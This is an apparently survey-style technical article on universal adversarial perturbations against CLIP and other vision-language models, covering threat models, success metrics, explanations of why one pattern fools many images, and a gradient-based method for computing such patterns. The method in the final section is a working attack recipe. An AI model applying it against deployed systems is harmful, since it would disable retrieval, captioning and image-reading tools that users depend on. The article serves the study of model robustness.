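# Universal adversarial perturbations against vision-language pre-trained models

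## Universal perturbations, the models they attack and how success is counted

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a fixed pattern of small changes in pixel values that, when added to images, makes a machine-learning model err on most of them. Researchers first found such patterns for image classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. Since 2023, several groups have searched for UAPs against vision-language pre-trained (VLP) models, which learn from very large collections of images paired with text. Developers reuse these models to search picture libraries, write captions or answer questions about a scene. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, and many chat models that accept pictures use its image encoder. A pattern that disables CLIP might therefore disable a lot of software whose developers never trained a vision model.

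### One pattern for every image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would see little or no difference. How slight is a matter of convention. A digital photograph stores three colour values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the change in any one of them. Most work on VLP models sets the cap at 12/255, which means at most 12 of the 255 brightness levels, up or down. The fraction appears because software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. If $\delta$ stands for the perturbation, a long list of numbers with one entry per colour value, the rule reads

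$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon .$$

The L-infinity norm on the left is the largest absolute value of any entry. It doesn't limit how many entries can be nonzero, so the attacker may shift every one of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 pixel image, the usual input size for CLIP, by up to 12 levels, a little under 5% of the range.

There is a practical reason to cap the perturbation at 12/255. When Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) varied the cap in *One Perturbation is Enough*, their attack performed much worse at 4/255, which they attributed to the perturbation being too faint to work on many different images. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 16/255 brought smaller gains. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists low caps among the cases where an attack transfers poorly to other models.

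Many attacks on VLP models compute a sample-specific perturbation, a fresh $\delta$ for each picture. The universal version asks for more. Its formal statement comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, whose patterns for image classifiers, presented at a conference in 2017, were the first of the kind. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which natural images come and $k(x)$ the label a classifier gives to image $x$. A single $\delta$ within the budget must satisfy

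$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\,k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\,\big]\;\ge\; 1-\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of images the attacker is content to miss. A sample-specific attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing $x$. Here $\delta$ comes first, and the probability runs over images that turn up afterwards. The reward for meeting this harder demand is that each new image costs the attacker one addition, with no further optimisation and no further access to the model. The inequality compares the label after the change with the label before it, and whether the earlier label was correct plays no part.

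A VLP model has no fixed list of labels, so the condition must compare the model's output with something else. Fang and colleagues require the output for the altered input to differ from the correct answer for whatever task the model performs. Their attack also replaces one word in each caption, which affects how their figures should be read. Most attacks in this literature are untargeted, so any wrong output will do. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, also make targeted perturbations, which push every image towards one text that the attacker chooses.

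Adversarial patches are closely related to universal perturbations but confine the change to a small, visible area. In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) paste their patch into the bottom right corner of each image. They give its budget as 0.03 and describe this as the percentage of noise in each sample, so it is not comparable to a budget of 12/255 (about 0.047).

### How the models bring image and text together

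CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The vectors have 512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 version and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). "ViT" means vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. The letter after "ViT" gives the model's size, and the final number is the side of a patch in pixels. Other versions of CLIP use a ResNet, an older convolutional design. The image and text interact only in the last step, when the dot product of the two embeddings gives a score for how well they match. *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) calls this a "shallow-interaction design".

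OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, a figure that *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) repeats in its summary of the model. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. The original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), states the aim as raising the cosine similarity of the $N$ real pairs in a batch while lowering that of the $N^2-N$ wrong pairings. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the embeddings of image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for the temperature, a scaling number that training also adjusts. The loss to minimise is

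$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction holds image $i$ fixed and measures the share of the total weight over all $N$ captions that falls on its own caption. The right-hand fraction holds the caption fixed and compares the images. The only supervision, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out, is the record of which text came with which image.

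A made-up example shows what an attacker can exploit. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with three captions, the first of which is its own, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The correct caption then holds about 67% of the weight. If a perturbation lowers the 0.3 to 0.1 and leaves the other two similarities unchanged, that share drops to 21% and a wrong caption ranks first. The attack can therefore succeed by making the image less similar to its own caption, without making it more similar to any other.

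CLIP compares image and text only once, at the end, while ALBEF, TCL, X-VLM and BLIP add fusion layers that use cross-attention to let the representation of each word draw on those of different parts of the image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) describes how the designs differ. ALBEF aligns the separate image and text embeddings with a contrastive loss before fusing them. TCL adds contrastive terms within each modality and ties the representation of a whole image or sentence to those of its parts. BLIP combines the contrastive loss with two other training tasks, judging whether an image and a text match and writing text from an image. Its developers also improved the data by generating new captions for web images and filtering out noisy ones. X-VLM follows the same general plan and ties texts to visual concepts at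 several levels of detail.

All four therefore draw matched images and texts together, as CLIP does, but differ from it in what happens next. ALBEF and TCL also take larger images, of 384 × 384 pixels, so Zhang and colleagues enlarge perturbations made on CLIP before testing them on these two models, and shrink perturbations made on these models before testing them on CLIP.

Large vision-language models (large VLMs) reuse the image encoder and discard most of the rest. Developers take an encoder of the CLIP type, connect it to a language model through a bridging network or by fine-tuning, and train the combination to generate text. Huang and colleagues test four of them:

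| Large VLM | Image encoder | Language model | Input size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | ViT-L/14, OpenAI CLIP | MPT-1B | 224 × 224 |
| LLaVA-7B (v1.5) | ViT-L/14, OpenAI CLIP | Vicuna-7B | 224 × 224 |
| MiniGPT4-v2 | ViT-G/14, EVA-CLIP | Llama2 Chat 7B | 448 × 448 |
| BLIP2 | ViT-G/14, EVA-CLIP | OPT-6.7B | 364 × 364 |

EVA-CLIP is a later training recipe for the same kind of encoder. The four models use only two encoder designs, so their results are less independent than results on four different designs would be.

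### What the models have to do

Zero-shot classification is the simplest task. CLIP embeds a short text for each candidate label and picks the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. The text embeddings take the place of a trained classifier's weights, as *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) explains, so the user needs no labelled examples. In image-text retrieval, the model ranks captions for a given image (text retrieval) or images for a given caption (image retrieval). In captioning, it writes a description of an image. In visual grounding, it locates the region of an image that a phrase describes, and in visual entailment, it decides whether a sentence follows from the image, contradicts it or does neither. In visual question answering, it answers a question about the image.

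Retrieval is the most common task in the literature, partly because every model studied can do it. Papers usually test it on Flickr30K, which has 31,783 photographs with five captions each, and MSCOCO, which has about 164,000 images with roughly five captions each. Of the six models that Fang and colleagues study (ALBEF, TCL, X-VLM, BLIP and two versions of CLIP), only ALBEF, TCL and X-VLM can do grounding, and only ALBEF and TCL can do entailment. The entailment results also rely on SNLI-VE, a dataset with many wrong labels, and Fang and colleagues include them only for completeness and reference.

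### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker, who has neither, can send the victim many queries and learn from the replies, but this costs money and looks suspicious. The alternative is to compute the perturbation on a publicly downloadable surrogate model and hope that it also works on the victim. Huang and colleagues consider this transfer approach more practical, and universal attacks on VLP models generally use it.

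Papers disagree about how to classify an intermediate case, in which a company downloads CLIP, leaves it unchanged and trains a single linear layer on top to sort its own photographs. The attacker can download the same CLIP but doesn't know the company's data or task. Zhou and colleagues call this "quasi-black-box" and argue that few users would retrain CLIP itself, since that would defeat the purpose of choosing it. Huang and colleagues call it white-box, because the attacker has the parent encoder of the victim's system. Zhou and colleagues describe a realistic situation, but the stricter label is safer for comparing results, because the attacker has access to everything between the pixels and the embedding and lacks only the last layer. Under the stricter rule, a test counts as black-box only if the surrogates don't include the victim's encoder, even when that encoder is part of a large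 VLM.

Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of transfer. In cross-data transfer, the perturbation still works on new images of the same kind, and in cross-domain transfer it also works on other datasets. In cross-model transfer, it works on models that were not used to make it. In cross-task transfer, a perturbation made to disrupt one task, such as retrieval, also disrupts another, such as captioning. They reserve the term "super transferability" for perturbations that transfer in all four ways.

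A universal perturbation must, by definition, transfer to images it was not computed from, but not every experiment tests this. Zhang and colleagues use the test sets of their datasets both to make the patterns and to evaluate them, so when they use the same dataset for both steps, they test the pattern on images it was computed from. Fang and colleagues use separate images for the two steps. Huang and colleagues credit neither group with a cross-domain experiment, although both make patterns on Flickr30K and test them on MSCOCO. The disagreement is probably about what counts as a domain. Flickr30K and MSCOCO both contain captioned photographs of everyday scenes, whereas the tests in *X-Transfer Attacks* also include traffic signs, car models and plates of food.

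### Counting successes

Nearly every paper reports an attack success rate (ASR), but they do not all define it the same way. For retrieval, Fang and colleagues consider only the pairs that the model matched correctly before the attack and report the share on which the attack succeeds. If a model finds a correct caption for 900 out of 1,000 photographs, and the perturbation makes it fail on 360 of those 900, the ASR is 360/900, or 40%. The 100 photographs on which the model had already failed are excluded, even if it happens to get a few of them right after the perturbation.

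What counts as correct depends on how far down the ranking one looks. R@1 demands a correct match in first place; R@5 and R@10 accept one anywhere among the first five or ten. The choice can change the whole impression of an attack. Fang and colleagues computed a perturbation on ALBEF, together with the replacement of one caption word, and tried it on Flickr30K against ALBEF itself and against a CLIP model with a ViT encoder:

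| Victim and direction | ASR at R@1 (%) | ASR at R@5 (%) | ASR at R@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (white-box), text retrieval | 90.13 | 83.67 | 80.50 |
| ALBEF (white-box), image retrieval | 88.82 | 80.02 | 75.17 |
| CLIP-ViT (black-box), text retrieval | 43.10 | 18.34 | 9.83 |
| CLIP-ViT (black-box), image retrieval | 65.93 | 41.03 | 31.14 |

For text retrieval on CLIP, the same attack scores 43.10% at R@1 but only 9.83% at R@10. A failure at R@1 can be as mild as the right caption slipping from first place to second. A failure at R@10 means that none of the photograph's own captions remains in the top ten. This happened in fewer than one in ten of the cases where CLIP had ranked one there before the attack, so someone scanning a short list of results would usually still find a correct caption. On ALBEF, where the attacker had the weights, the choice of cut-off hardly matters because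 the right captions are mostly gone from the top ten. R@1, the figure papers usually put in their main tables, therefore exaggerates the effect of a transferred attack much more than that of a white-box one.

The success rate also depends on the test dataset. Against the same CLIP model, a perturbation made on ALBEF with Flickr30K images reaches 43.10% at R@1 on Flickr30K and 63.68% on MSCOCO, although no MSCOCO data was used to make it. The gap is probably due to the larger number of captions compared with each MSCOCO query, which gives more near matches a chance to outrank the correct one, rather than to the perturbation working better on unfamiliar data.

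Captioning has no correct pairs to count, and for such tasks Huang and colleagues use a relative fall in the score:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's score on the original images and $s_{\text{adv}}$ its score on the perturbed ones. The score may be accuracy, or CIDEr, which rates a machine-written caption by its agreement with captions that people wrote and which can exceed 100. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a perturbation made on CLIP lowered BLIP's CIDEr score on MSCOCO from 131.4 to 114.8. They report the scores alone; the formula turns them into (131.4 − 114.8)/131.4, an ASR of 12.6%.

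The figure could come from a few ruined captions or from a slight loss of precision in all of them, so it does not mean that one caption in eight was wrong. It also depends on the metric. Zhang and colleagues scored the same captions with four other metrics, and the same formula gives drops of 11.5% for BLEU-4, 10.6% for SPICE, 8.5% for METEOR and 5.5% for ROUGE-L.

When the score is plain accuracy, the relative fall is close, but not identical, to the share of lost pairs. In the earlier example, the model was right on 900 of 1,000 photographs and lost 360 of them. If it now gets 20 of the 100 it originally got wrong right, the share of lost pairs stays at 40%, but accuracy drops from 90% to 56%, a relative fall of 37.8%. The relative fall can also be negative. Huang and colleagues record −0.9% for the AdvCLIP patch on OpenFlamingo's MSCOCO captions, meaning the captions scored slightly better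 with the patch.

Two other definitions of ASR can confuse readers. Zhang and colleagues define ASR for retrieval as the percentage of adversarial examples that deceive the model, without specifying whether the total includes queries that had already failed before the attack. Zhou and colleagues define it as the absolute drop, in percentage points, in accuracy or mean average precision (a score for the quality of a whole ranking). If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the ASR is 40 by their definition and 50% by the relative formula. Several older attacks have a negative ASR in their comparison. They suggest that a failed perturbation may accidentally bring images closer to CLIP's training data, but chance variation around an effect of zero would also explain the negative values.

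Zhou and colleagues also report a fooling rate, the percentage of all test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used a similar term, fooling ratio, for the percentage of images whose label changes. Fooling rate and ASR can differ widely within one experiment. For example, a patch made on the NUS-WIDE dataset had a fooling rate of 96.00% and an ASR of 59.68 against a classifier built on CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and tested on Wikipedia images. If the fooling rate follows its definition, the classifier was right on only about 64% of the images before the attack and 4% under it.

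## Why one perturbation can mislead a model on many images

The definition of a universal perturbation does not guarantee that one exists. An image classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with its own label, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. A sample-specific attack only needs a short path from one image across the nearest boundary. A universal perturbation must carry most images across a boundary with the same small step, which would be impossible if the shortest paths from different images pointed in unrelated directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such perturbations, showing that they exist, and researchers have since proposed several explanations of why they work.

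### The first algorithm

The algorithm starts with an empty perturbation, $v=0$, and takes a set of training images one at a time. If the current $v$ already changes the label of an image, the algorithm moves on to the next. If it doesn't, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push this image, with $v$ already added, across the boundary:

$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad k(x_i+v+r)\neq k(x_i).$$

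The procedure adds $\Delta v_i$ to $v$ and, if the sum exceeds the budget, replaces it with the closest perturbation within the budget. It makes several passes through the images, stopping once $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of them. A step for one image could easily undo the effect on an earlier one, and nothing in the procedure prevents this. The procedure still succeeds, which is a first sign that the steps for different images are compatible.

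Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six convolutional networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They used 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations changed between 77.8% (for the VGG-19 network) and 93.7% (for VGG-F) of the labels. For every network, this rate was within two percentage points of the rate on the training images. For the GoogLeNet network, 500 training images, which can represent at most half of the classes, were enough to change more than 30% of the labels.

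The same model can have several universal perturbations. Five runs on GoogLeNet, each with the images in a different order, produced five perturbations that look alike but are almost perpendicular, with normalised inner products no higher than 0.1.

### Shared directions near the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared universal perturbations with random noise on a network called CaffeNet, giving both a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image. The universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while random noise changed only 10%. Random noise would need to be about ten times as long to fool the network on most images. They argue that the best universal perturbation would also need to be about that long if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations.

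They then looked for the agreement directly. For each image, they computed the shortest step to the boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary and so gives its orientation there. They scaled these steps to equal length, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which show how strongly the columns concentrate along a few directions. The singular values decline slowly for random columns but fell quickly for CaffeNet, so most of the steps lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images. A random vector from the span of the 100 leading directions, again of length 2,000, changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images.

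That is almost four times the rate for unrestricted noise but less than half the rate for the algorithm's own perturbation. The authors attribute the gap to the algorithm choosing the best direction in the subspace instead of a random one. A follow-up by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, gives the curvature of the decision boundaries as a second reason.

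The follow-up first considers flat boundaries. The authors prove that if each image is at distance 1 from its boundary, and the shortest steps across the boundaries all lie close to an $m$-dimensional subspace, then there is a vector of length proportional to $\sqrt m$ such that adding or subtracting it takes most images across. Random noise in $d$ dimensions needs a length proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is far greater when $m$ is small. In deep networks, however, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, and the guarantee becomes too weak to explain perturbations as small as those the algorithm finds.

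Curvature helps to close the gap. Imagine standing near a long flat wall and walking parallel to it: you never reach it. If the wall curves around you, walking sideways brings you to it as well. The authors call this positive curvature. They prove that if the boundaries near most images curve in this way, with strength at least $\kappa$, along most directions of a shared $m$-dimensional subspace, there is a universal perturbation of length about

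$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

Strong curvature makes both terms small. To test the idea, they used LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They estimated the shared curved directions from 100 images and drew random vectors from the subspace these directions span. The vectors changed nearly 85% of the labels on new images, at a fifth of the length random noise would need. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest steps did worse on the same network. This comparison is more informative than comparing the 85% with CaffeNet's 38%, because those two figures come from different networks and datasets.

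*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* concludes that the curvature of class boundaries is the governing factor. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports experiments supporting a different hypothesis, that these boundaries are largely linear. The two may conflict less than they seem, because the first paper also finds that boundaries are close to flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. Both papers support the idea of shared directions. In the 2019 experiments, sample-specific perturbations pointed roughly the same way as the universal perturbation for their class.

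### How a perturbation moves embeddings

CLIP has no fixed list of labels and hence no fixed decision boundaries, so an explanation in terms of a network's internal vectors carries over to it more easily. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, provide one, though they developed it on classifiers. Let $f(x)$ be the output of some layer for image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

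$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta .$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output number changes with each pixel value, measured at the image $x$. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses the same approximation for CLIP's image encoder, although for sample-specific attacks. The perturbation of a given size that moves the output furthest is the leading singular vector of $J(x)$. For a universal perturbation, Khrulkov and Oseledets add up the movement over a batch of images and maximise the total:

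$$\max_\delta\ \sum_j\|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty=\epsilon .$$

The exponent $q$ sets how heavily large changes in individual output values count, and most experiments use $q = 10$. Solving this problem amounts to stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix and finding its leading singular vector.

The method needs few images. A perturbation computed from 64 images using an early layer of VGG-19, with a budget of 10/255, changed the predicted label for about 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images. With only 16 images, the figure was still 56%. The earlier algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached roughly 20% when Khrulkov and Oseledets ran it on 128 images.

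A linear encoder shows why a few images might be enough. If $f(x)=Wx+b$, the Jacobian is the same matrix $W$ at every image, so a perturbation $\delta$ shifts every embedding by exactly $W\delta$, and one image is enough to find the perturbation that shifts them furthest. In a deep network, the Jacobian changes from image to image, and a perturbation is universal to the extent that the Jacobians at different images share their leading directions. The result with 16 images suggests that these directions overlap substantially in the early layers of VGG-19, but this is an inference from fooling rates, because Khrulkov and Oseledets don't measure the overlap itself.

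Whether a perturbation causes errors depends on the direction in which it moves a layer's output, as well as how far. In VGG-19, the layer with a singular value of about 785 gave a fooling rate of 60%, while a later layer with a value of about 3,064 gave 52%.

A made-up example in three dimensions shows how size and direction work together in a model like CLIP. Two images have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each has a caption with the same embedding. A third, unrelated caption lies at (0, 0, 1). Now let a perturbation add (0, 0, $s$) to both images. The cosine similarities of either image become

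$$\text{own caption: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},\qquad \text{third caption: }\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} .$$

With $s=2$, the similarity to the correct caption is 0.447 and to the third caption 0.894, so the model mismatches both images. With $s=0.5$, the two values swap, so both images still match their correct captions and the attack fails. The attack succeeds only when $s$ exceeds 1. Reversing the sign to $s=-2$ also makes it fail, because the correct caption still scores 0.447 while the third scores −0.894.

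Text retrieval fails completely in this example at $s=2$, but image retrieval still works. The first caption scores 0.447 with its own image and 0 with the other, so the correct image still ranks first. In general, if every image embedding moves by the same vector $d$, every image's dot product with caption $t$ changes by the same amount, $d\cdot t$. This amount varies between captions, so the shift can change how captions rank for a given image. The ranking of images for a given caption can change only because the model then rescales each embedding to length 1.

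Real attacks damage both text retrieval and image retrieval. One perturbation by Huang and colleagues, added to every image, lowered the R@1 scores of nine CLIP encoders by an average of about 64% for text retrieval and 59% for image retrieval. An identical shift of all embeddings would be unlikely to cause both drops, unless the rescaling differed a lot between images. More probably, the perturbation moves the embeddings of different images by different amounts or in different directions.

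### What is known about CLIP's embedding space

Recent studies of CLIP's embeddings help show which shifts would do harm. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes how CLIP places images and texts in separate regions that a flat surface can divide, and attributes this "modality gap" to the encoders' state before training and to the contrastive loss. Moving all the text embeddings along the gap had inconsistent effects on performance. As the example above suggests, a large common shift can be harmless if it changes an image's similarity to every caption by about the same amount, because the captions then keep the same ranking.

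According to *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), the effect of changing the gap depends jointly on the change and the "readout", which is how a task turns embeddings into an answer. The contrast between text and image retrieval in the three-dimensional example is a simple case of this. The success rate on one task may therefore be a poor measure of how far a perturbation has moved the embeddings.

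The example is also unrealistic in that its two images are perpendicular. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites earlier evidence that CLIP's embeddings lie on a thin, off-centre ellipsoidal shell. Because the shell is off-centre, the embeddings share a component, and the differences that separate right from wrong captions make up less of each vector. A shift much smaller than the threshold of 1 might then be enough. The paper uses this geometry to explain why small rewordings of a text can disrupt the model's results. The same explanation could plausibly apply to images, but that goes beyond the paper's argument.

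*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) comes closer to a test on images. It computed the directions in which a dataset's embeddings vary most, then searched for small pixel changes that would move an image along them. Changes below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the usual budget of 12/255, could move an image a long way. Although the directions were common to the dataset, the search started from a particular image. The result therefore does not show whether one pattern could move most images along the same direction, which is the important question for universal attacks.

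### The perturbation as the dominant feature

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) argues for a rival explanation, in which a universal perturbation acts as the signal for the network and the image acts as noise, the reverse of how people usually think of them.

They gave a classifier the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the logits (its scores for all classes) for each. They then calculated how closely the logits for the sum correlated with those for each part. To check the method, they first tested it on 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, adding the two images in each pair. In 445 cases, the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two images, and in 96% of those cases that image's logits correlated more closely with the sum's than the other image's did.

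When a universal perturbation steered VGG-19 towards the class "sea lion", the logits for the altered image followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the clean image. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the logits more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. With sample-specific perturbations, the image remained the stronger influence even though the network misclassified it. The plots in the main text all use the same randomly chosen photograph, and the supplement shows other images and networks.

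If images act only as background noise, it should hardly matter which images an attacker uses to compute the pattern. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed targeted perturbations from ImageNet and from three unrelated collections of photographs. With each of the four sets, the perturbations made GoogLeNet assign between 58.9% and 60.0% of ImageNet test images to the target class, averaged over eight targets. But perturbations computed from plain white images or random noise worked less well, which is unexpected if images act only as noise. Perhaps the pattern has to be computed on realistic images to overcome the content of other realistic images.

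The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that many different images will get the same wrong label. In the three-dimensional example, a common shift moves both images to the third caption. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that an undefended classifier gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label, even though the attack had no target label. This result is consistent with both explanations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found a few "dominant labels" on GoogLeNet, and hypothesized that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

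The embeddings should end up in different places under the two explanations. A common shift moves every image by the same vector and preserves the differences between images. With $s=2$, the two perturbed images in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the encoder can still distinguish them. A dominant feature would bring all images to nearly the same point, close to the embedding of the perturbation alone, so the displacement would depend on where each image started. Measuring $f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for many images, along with the similarity between the perturbed images, would show which description is more accurate. The losses in image retrieval suggest a dominant feature, since a model can't pick out the right image if all the images have nearly the same embedding. This evidence is indirect, though, and the actual effect may well be somewhere between the two.

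Another test is to subtract the perturbation instead of adding it, which would move the output in the opposite direction if the response were linear. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, moved images along the strongly curved directions of several classifiers and tracked the class scores. In one case, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes made a network label a deer, and most other images, as a frog. Subtracting the stripes had the same effect. This is inconsistent with a linear response but could be explained by a curved boundary. It could also be explained by the network treating the stripes as a feature, since swapping light and dark leaves a striped pattern.

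Jetley and colleagues also found that these are the directions the networks rely on to classify ordinary images, and that suppressing the response to them reduces accuracy. This partly reconciles the two explanations. Different images may share a vulnerable direction because the network uses movement along it as evidence for a class, whatever else the image contains. This seems the most convincing account so far for classifiers, but the experiments don't cover models that match images with text.

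### The patterns that CLIP encoders produce

The clearest visual evidence from CLIP comes from Huang and colleagues, whose X-Transfer method computes a perturbation on a changing selection of CLIP encoders. Many of the resulting patterns look like buildings with fragments of meaningless lettering in between, whereas earlier untargeted perturbations mostly had no recognisable content. The X-Transfer patterns became clearer as the pool of encoders grew, and the clearer patterns had higher attack success rates.

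To find out what a CLIP encoder makes of these patterns, the authors added a perturbation to the images of seven datasets and recorded which labels OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model chose:

| Dataset | Most frequent labels under the perturbation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | ray (99.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | ship (87.6%), airplane (8.6%) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | snow or ice warning (76.0%), stop (4.3%) |
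| SUN397 (scenes) | cheese factory (30.7%), trench (10.7%) |
| ImageNet (objects) | jay (18.0%), dust jacket (3.4%) |
| Food101 (dishes) | cheese plate (16.7%), grilled cheese sandwich (14.6%) |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | Bentley Arnage (9.8%), Honda Odyssey (8.0%) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that encoders detect different things in the pattern from what people see. Their case is strongest for SUN397 and ImageNet, whose labels include several kinds of building. The traffic-sign, food and car datasets have no building labels. "Dust jacket", the paper cover of a book, is also not so far from what people see, given the lettering. Several large VLMs described perturbed landscapes as a book or album cover, sometimes with a building or a city on it. These were a few selected examples, but they suggest that the models detect some of what people see.

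The table also offers some support for the dominant-feature account. If a perturbation competes with the image for influence on the model, it should dominate more easily when the image is blurred. One label accounts for almost all predictions on the two CIFAR datasets and on traffic signs, where many of the images are small and contain little detail once enlarged. On the other four datasets, which have more detailed photographs, no label exceeds 31%. The number of labels can't fully explain this difference, because CIFAR-100 and Food101 have almost the same number. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the evidence is only suggestive.

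To find out where the patterns come from, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for four CLIP encoders that others had fine-tuned on RSICD, a dataset of captioned aerial and satellite images. The perturbations resembled such images, whether they were computed on RSICD or on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In a separate test with general-purpose encoders, computing the perturbation on MSCOCO instead of ImageNet lowered the attack's average success rate in zero-shot classification only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The encoder thus seems to shape the pattern more than the attacker's choice of images does, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues had found for targeted attacks on classifiers.

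The label frequencies and success rates were measured, but the resemblance to buildings or satellite images is judged from a few published pictures, without ratings from independent viewers or a numerical comparison. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the patterns reflect the encoders' pre-training data, and speculate that building-like patterns are especially harmful to encoders trained on web images. They can't check this against the data because the large web collections come without a detailed account of what their images show. The satellite experiment only partly supports the hypothesis, because those encoders were fine-tuned on the RSICD images after their general pre-training.

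A simpler possibility is that an attacker's pattern works because of its edges and only happens to remind people of a building. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that their most effective perturbations were full of edges, and suggested that these disrupt edge detection in a network's early layers. Buildings, lettering and aerial views of towns are also full of edges. Rearranging the pattern to keep the edges but remove the building would help to decide between the two explanations.

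## Finding the perturbation by gradient steps on the pixels

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs class labels, which VLP models lack. Most attacks on these models therefore measure how far the perturbation moves an image's embedding, then adjust the pixel values to move it further.

### The basic loop

The attacker needs a surrogate model and a collection of captioned images. Let $f$ be the surrogate's image encoder, $g$ its text encoder and $\delta$ the perturbation, which starts at zero or as faint random noise. In each round, the attacker draws a small batch of images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, adds the same $\delta$ to every image and computes a loss that measures the damage. Zhang and colleagues use

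$$L_1=\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),f(x_i)\big)+\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),g(t_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how much two embeddings differ. The image term on the left grows as the altered image moves away from the original, and the caption term on the right grows as it moves away from the caption. For $\ell$ they choose the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares probability distributions, so each embedding must first become a list of positive numbers that add up to 1.

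The gradient of $L_1$ shows, for each entry of $\delta$, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then updates the perturbation:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L_1)\big).$$

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every entry moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$, and clipping cuts off whatever exceeds the budget $\epsilon$. The L-infinity cap limits each entry separately, so moving one pixel less leaves no extra room for another. If the loss is roughly linear over one step, moving every entry by the full $\alpha$ therefore increases the loss the most. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it performs gradient ascent on the loss.

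The perturbation becomes universal because each step sums the gradients over a batch of images. Suppose that, for one pixel value, three images have gradients of +2, +1 and −4. The sum is −1, so the value goes down, even though increasing it would have worked better against two of the three images. Over many batches, effects specific to single images largely cancel out, leaving the directions that many images share.

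When $\delta$ is zero, the gradient of the image term is also zero, because the altered image and the original coincide and their difference is at its minimum. An attack that uses only this term therefore has to start from noise, whereas the caption term can provide a nonzero gradient from the first step.

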